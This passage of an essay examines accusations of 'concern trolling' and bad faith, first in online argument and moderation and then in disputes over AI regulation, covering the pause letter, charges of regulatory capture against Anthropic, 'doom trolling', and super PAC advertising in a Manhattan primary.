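Davis (2023), in *Assume Bad Faith*, went further and argued that hidden motives are so common that "bad faith" is a useless charge. He uses the term for any gap between apparent and real reasons, including self-deception, so it covers far more than concern trolling. He usually advises answering the argument and treating the speaker's intentions as off topic. If that fails, he suggests naming the specific motive one suspects, so the other person has something definite to answer. He also thinks it matters little to a listener whether a speaker is lying or biased. If someone says a green apple is red, the listener ends up equally wrong whether the speaker is lying or wearing tinted glasses.

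Judging an argument separately from its motive works well when readers can check the argument. If the commenter says that the march route passes a hospital and will block ambulances, campaigners can look at a map. If they confirm the problem, they need another route, even though the developer's employee may have raised it gladly. People find it difficult to separate the two. In experiments described by Boston College, participants who knew exactly how accurate a claim was still called it false more often when they thought its source meant to deceive.

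It works less well for testimony. "I was on the last march and people laughed at us" is evidence only if the writer was there and is telling the truth. Several people who replied to Davis made versions of this point. One noted that, unlike a liar, a biased but honest person can still be trusted on simple facts about their own life, such as whether they have ever eaten squid.

Selective evidence falls in between. A commenter might list three real marches that backfired and leave out ten that worked. An impostor would do this on purpose and a pessimist might do it without noticing, so Davis is right that the listener faces much the same problem either way. Readers can ask how the commenter chose the three, and look for others.

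Motive also matters when time is short. Davis acknowledges that a liar resists correction more than a biased person does, and his critics replied that people need to know which one they face before spending an evening on a careful answer. An impostor can produce new worries for as long as anyone will respond to them. In *When Should we Argue?*, Levy (2026) points out that nobody can argue people out of a view they don't hold. He and his colleagues asked Australians whether Canada's armed forces were breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of those who said yes, 66 per cent also endorsed a cover-up of 5G networks spreading COVID, compared with 3 per cent of everyone else, and Levy concludes that many were joking. Still, an answer wasted on the person who asked may be useful to others who read it.

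### Managing without a verdict on motive

Some moderators try to judge motive. Under the Boing Boing forum's rules, as explained in the post *On the concept of "good faith"*, moderators may remove a post if they think the user has an ulterior motive or doesn't believe what they are saying. Because people judge sincerity badly, most of the posts removed under such a rule will be sincere unless pretenders are common or the moderators have outside evidence.

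Rules about conduct are easier to apply fairly. The library campaign could keep a page of answers to common worries and require anyone who raises one again to say what the answer missed. It could also limit how often one person starts the same argument, keep tactical disputes in their own thread and ask everyone to disclose jobs or payments connected with the site. An impostor might lie about the payments, but the lie would clearly break a rule, and a trace could expose it. Terzian and Corbalán's radio caller was likewise out of order whatever his motive, because the host had asked for tattooed women's experiences and he had none.

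Reminding someone to assume good faith can start a quarrel. Wikipedia's essay "Assume the assumption of good faith" warns that citing the rule can suggest that someone has broken it. It's usually better to ask for a missing source or link to an earlier answer.

A reader who can't moderate can still verify factual claims where possible and give little weight to personal stories from unknown accounts, including encouraging ones. If a stranger says a march is doomed, the reader could ask a few campaigners they know whether they are going before deciding to stay at home. Anyone who finds evidence such as a server log or a record of payment should publish it so others can judge what it proves.

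## Who has been charged with it in the argument over AI, and do the charges hold?

Three camps make most of these charges. AI-safety advocates want limits on AI development, mainly because they fear a catastrophe or a loss of human control. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI fast and with little regulation. AI-ethics critics prioritise the harms that AI already causes, such as bias, labour abuses and the concentration of power. Many people fit two of these descriptions, or none.

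Few accusers use the words "concern trolling". Most say "regulatory capture", "distraction" or "grift", which are different accusations. In the strict sense, a concern troll is a hidden opponent who claims to share a group's goal in order to undermine it. That shared goal is hard to identify here because nearly everyone claims to want AI to benefit humanity, so it helps to ask which narrower goal the accused is supposedly pretending to share.

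### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Ethan Siegel, an astrophysicist who writes for Big Think, called the letter "concern trolling."

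Siegel pointed to Musk's inconsistency, and Musk's record is awkward. He incorporated an AI company in the month the letter came out, and by November it had released a chatbot. A six-month pause in frontier development would have given a newcomer time to catch up. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that the letter wasn't aimed at any one company and that Musk had no part in drafting it.

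The inconsistency is weak evidence against Musk, because he had been warning about AI in public since 2014, and people who think a technology is dangerous sometimes decide they had better build it themselves. It is no evidence against Bengio, Russell or the many other signatories who had no such company to help.

The signatories also stated their aim openly, by asking for a halt in the letter's title. A concern troll in the strict sense would have posed as a supporter of bigger training runs while trying to discourage them. If the fears in the letter were exaggerated, the signatories were wrong, and an accuser could show that by arguing about what the systems can do. To show pretence, Siegel would have needed evidence that the signatories didn't believe their own warning, and one signatory's business plans aren't such evidence.

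### Anthropic and "regulatory capture"

The best-known accusation from the accelerationist side does not use the term "concern trolling". On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark of Anthropic and also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

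Regulatory capture means that a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. As Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Sacks's version of the charge is that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, and that these rules then eliminate startups and freely downloadable models. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and again in November, this time against a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for regulating the leading laboratories.

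Amodei's reply in August was mostly about the content of the rules. He said Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the laws it has backed exempt firms below a certain level of revenue or training spending. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, does reserve its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kahn sided with Amodei on the principle. He noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, but he conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

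The commercial interest is real. Kahn reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and a company that size can afford compliance lawyers. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that analysts and former government evaluators thought both companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules.

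But a financial interest doesn't prove pretence, because anyone who runs a leading AI company would profit from friendly regulation, whether or not they worry about AI. People who worry may also be unusually likely to start a company that advertises its caution, in which case their worry explains their financial interest. Financial interests don't all favour alarm, either. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

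Amodei's statements from before he had anything to sell are better evidence. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, and others. At the time, Amodei had no job in technology, OpenAI didn't exist, and he wouldn't found Anthropic for about seven years. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. He first discussed the risk before he had any competitors, so he probably didn't invent a fear of AI to hold them back.

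Alexander, a blogger long sympathetic to AI-safety advocates, also points to people with less to gain. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. This is good evidence that people can hold the fear without being paid to, but only indirect evidence about whether Amodei holds it.

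Alexander concludes that the corporate-plot stories are "clearly false", which goes a little too far for regulatory capture. A sincere person can still favour rules that suit their company, perhaps without noticing. In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen distinguished sincere advocates from self-interested ones, borrowing an old comparison with Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it was good for business. He thought some AI executives were bootleggers. The comparison doesn't obviously account for someone who is both, as Amodei may be.

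Even if Sacks is right about the strategy, it isn't quite concern trolling, because he doesn't suggest that Anthropic secretly wants AI to be unsafe. Anthropic might instead be faking its stated support for the success of American AI companies in general. If it really wanted the others to fail, its warnings would be a rival's advice to slow down, presented as a colleague's, and would meet the strict definition. The nearest thing to evidence for this is a story from the investor Gavin Baker, who said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks noted that Amodei hadn't addressed it himself. The story is weak evidence because it is second-hand and the company denies it, and a prediction of dominance wouldn't show that the fear of AI was fake.

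People can judge the proposed rules without settling any of this. In October 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), who worries about AI at least as much as Anthropic does, attacked it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought the terms were bad and that Anthropic had opened by asking for too little. Anthropic's head of federal affairs answered that the draft put already published ideas into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Both men were arguing about the bill's text and could point to the clauses they meant.

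### Grifts and "doom trolling"

Andreessen, another accelerationist, put the charge more crudely. According to *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, when campaigners offered an expenses-paid, month-long residency to people who make videos about AI's dangers, he commented that the "inner party of AI doomerism" was a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" funded by dark money. He described the "outer party" as young people who believe the propaganda. So he accuses a small core of pretending and accepts that most of the movement is sincere. In the comment, he doesn't identify the core or explain how he knows what its members think.

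The phrase "concern trolling" is hard to find in the AI disputes of 2025 and 2026. The closest well-documented term is "doom trolling", which the computer scientist Cal Newport used in a New York Times article and then on his own site. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport (2026) asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that nothing can be done while less cautious car makers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same with a report on AI systems that improve themselves.

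Newport argues that if the companies believe their products might cause disaster, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of shareholders. He doesn't say which is true, and in the first case their concern is sincere.

Another possibility, which the companies themselves offer, is that they believe the danger is real but think quitting would leave the field to people who care less. The comparison with Ford is misleading here, because Ford can end the danger from a truck by no longer making it, while dangerous AI might arrive even if Anthropic closed tomorrow. The companies' argument is suspiciously convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, and Newport can fairly say that it doesn't excuse them. But then he is accusing them of acting badly on a belief they hold, which has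 little to do with trolling.

### Extinction as a distraction

AI-ethics critics make a charge closer to the strict sense of concern trolling. The pause letter cited research by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of language models. Within days, several of those researchers replied that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored harms companies were already causing. Critics have since added the claim that companies welcome this focus on the future.

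Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that earlier industries spread doubt, while big AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated systems, doesn't use the words "concern trolling", but his accusation fits the term. In his account, the companies claim to share regulators' goal of keeping AI from doing harm, but raise a worry that draws regulators away from the harms they could act on now.

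The cigarette case is so damning because the companies' internal papers later came out, including a 1969 memo that described doubt as "our product". Kayser-Bril's comparison needs similar evidence, such as a message in which an AI executive privately laughs at the extinction risk or explains that talk of it will distract legislators from copyright and bias. The early record that Alexander collects suggests the opposite, at least for Amodei, and the distraction story doesn't easily explain why many academics with nothing to sell share the fear.

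Whether talk of extinction distracts anyone is a separate question, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi partly tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then asked how worried they were. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still worried them more.

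This is decent evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, newsrooms and grant-makers, which do have fixed hours, pages and budgets, and where a hearing on rogue AI could well displace one on hiring software. It also can't show whether a company is sincere, since a company might talk about extinction purely as a diversion and distract nobody, or talk about it honestly and still crowd out other concerns.

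Not all critics in this camp think the worry is a ruse. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), another AlgorithmWatch publication, says that the group takes both present and long-term risks seriously, and that it objects to extreme positions, whether hopeful or gloomy, because they make for poor governance. This is a disagreement about priorities, so an opponent can answer it without having to prove that anyone is sincere.

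No prominent AI safety advocate seems to have accused the ethics critics of faking their concerns in return, though relations between the two camps are bad enough that one would expect it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that the two communities "despise each other". The closest charges come from other people and have other targets.

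*Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* argues that people who attack AI over its water use are driven by a psychological need "wearing the costume" of environmental concern. It targets the "anti-AI crowd" in general, but grants that there are good reasons to criticise the industry. It accuses nobody of pretending, because it describes people who have fooled themselves.

Andrew Ng, who teaches and invests in AI, alleges a deliberate tactic in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he objects to organisations that survey the public for whatever message will turn it against AI. He cites a British study which found that warnings of extinction had largely failed, while warfare and the environment worked better and job losses and harm to children moved people to act. A group that feared extinction but campaigned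 on AI's water use because that polled well would be hiding its main reason. It wouldn't be concern trolling, because it wouldn't want to harm the environmental cause. Nor does testing messages prove that a group is hiding its main reason, since campaigners who care about five things will naturally lead with the one that people listen to. Ng sensibly suggests looking at whether a group's position stays consistent over time, although an honest group can change its emphasis too.

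### The advertisements against Alex Bores

The strongest evidence of a hidden aim comes from a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, entered the race in October 2025. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited money on elections), set out to stop him. It opposes strict AI regulation, and its largest funders in 2025 were Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife.

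An early advertisement against Bores warned that AI laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. In January 2026 Think Big, the super PAC Leading the Future's affiliate for Democratic races, attacked him over immigration instead. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company that had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* quotes the narrator as saying, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's backers.

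Bores called this hypocrisy. He said he had quit over the ICE contract while the people now attacking him had profited from it, and his campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter over the advertisement. Josh Vlasto, who worked for both Leading the Future and Think Big, accused Bores of hypocrisy in return. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) quotes him as saying that Bores had spent years "inside the very systems he attacks" and should disclose everything he did there. Vlasto added that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican affiliate and not to Think Big. Palantir itself wasn't a donor either, and CNN corrected Wright's story to say that none of the company's current executives were among Leading the Future's donors.

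Voters had some reason to ask about Palantir. Bores's time there overlapped with the ICE contract, and City & State notes that the controversy began well before he left. But he says he never worked on that contract and kept immigration out of his work for the Justice Department. Common Dreams reports that current and former Palantir employees told Fast Company they found the advertisement highly deceptive.

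Nobody prominent seems to have called the advertisement concern trolling, though it comes closer than anything above. Think Big spoke to Manhattan Democrats as if it shared their alarm about deportations. But Leading the Future's stated mission concerns AI and doesn't mention immigration, and Vlasto's statement complained that Bores wanted to hand AI oversight to "Albany bureaucrats". The group's own words therefore provide evidence from outside the advertisement that the alarm was feigned.

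The charge of concern trolling still doesn't fit perfectly. Lonsdale supports Donald Trump, but nobody has shown that Leading the Future as a whole opposes limits on ICE, and it may not care. The advertisement also did little harm to the cause it invoked, because most of Bores's rivals wanted to abolish ICE as well, and a voter who switched to one of them gave up nothing on immigration. It threatened his work on AI instead. "Bad faith" is a better description, since the advertisement's professed aim was not its real one.

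More AI money went to help Bores than to hurt him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports $8 million spent against him and $19 million spent for him by groups that included one backed by Anthropic. KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) gives a total of more than $29 million from AI and technology groups. On 23 June Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote.

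The advertisements probably didn't decide the race. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. One of Bores's allies told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. The ally had an interest in saying this, but the super PAC didn't claim credit for Bores's defeat. It also gained little from the result, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too.

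Groups that favour regulation use the same method. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC tied to it. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that super PACs on both sides in Texas had bland names and mostly ran advertisements that didn't mention AI.

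In North Carolina, a super PAC aligned with Public First Action spent over $1.6 million in the last week of a Democratic primary to support Valerie Foushee, the sitting congresswoman, who won. Andrabi (2026), in *AI Is the New AIPAC*, writes that the advertisements showed her as a fighter against Trump and ICE and didn't mention AI. They also didn't mention that her opponent, Nida Allam, wanted a federal ban on new data centres and that Foushee didn't. Andrabi isn't neutral, since he works for a group that backed Allam, but the omission matters because voters who cared about AI couldn't learn from the advertisements where either candidate stood on it.
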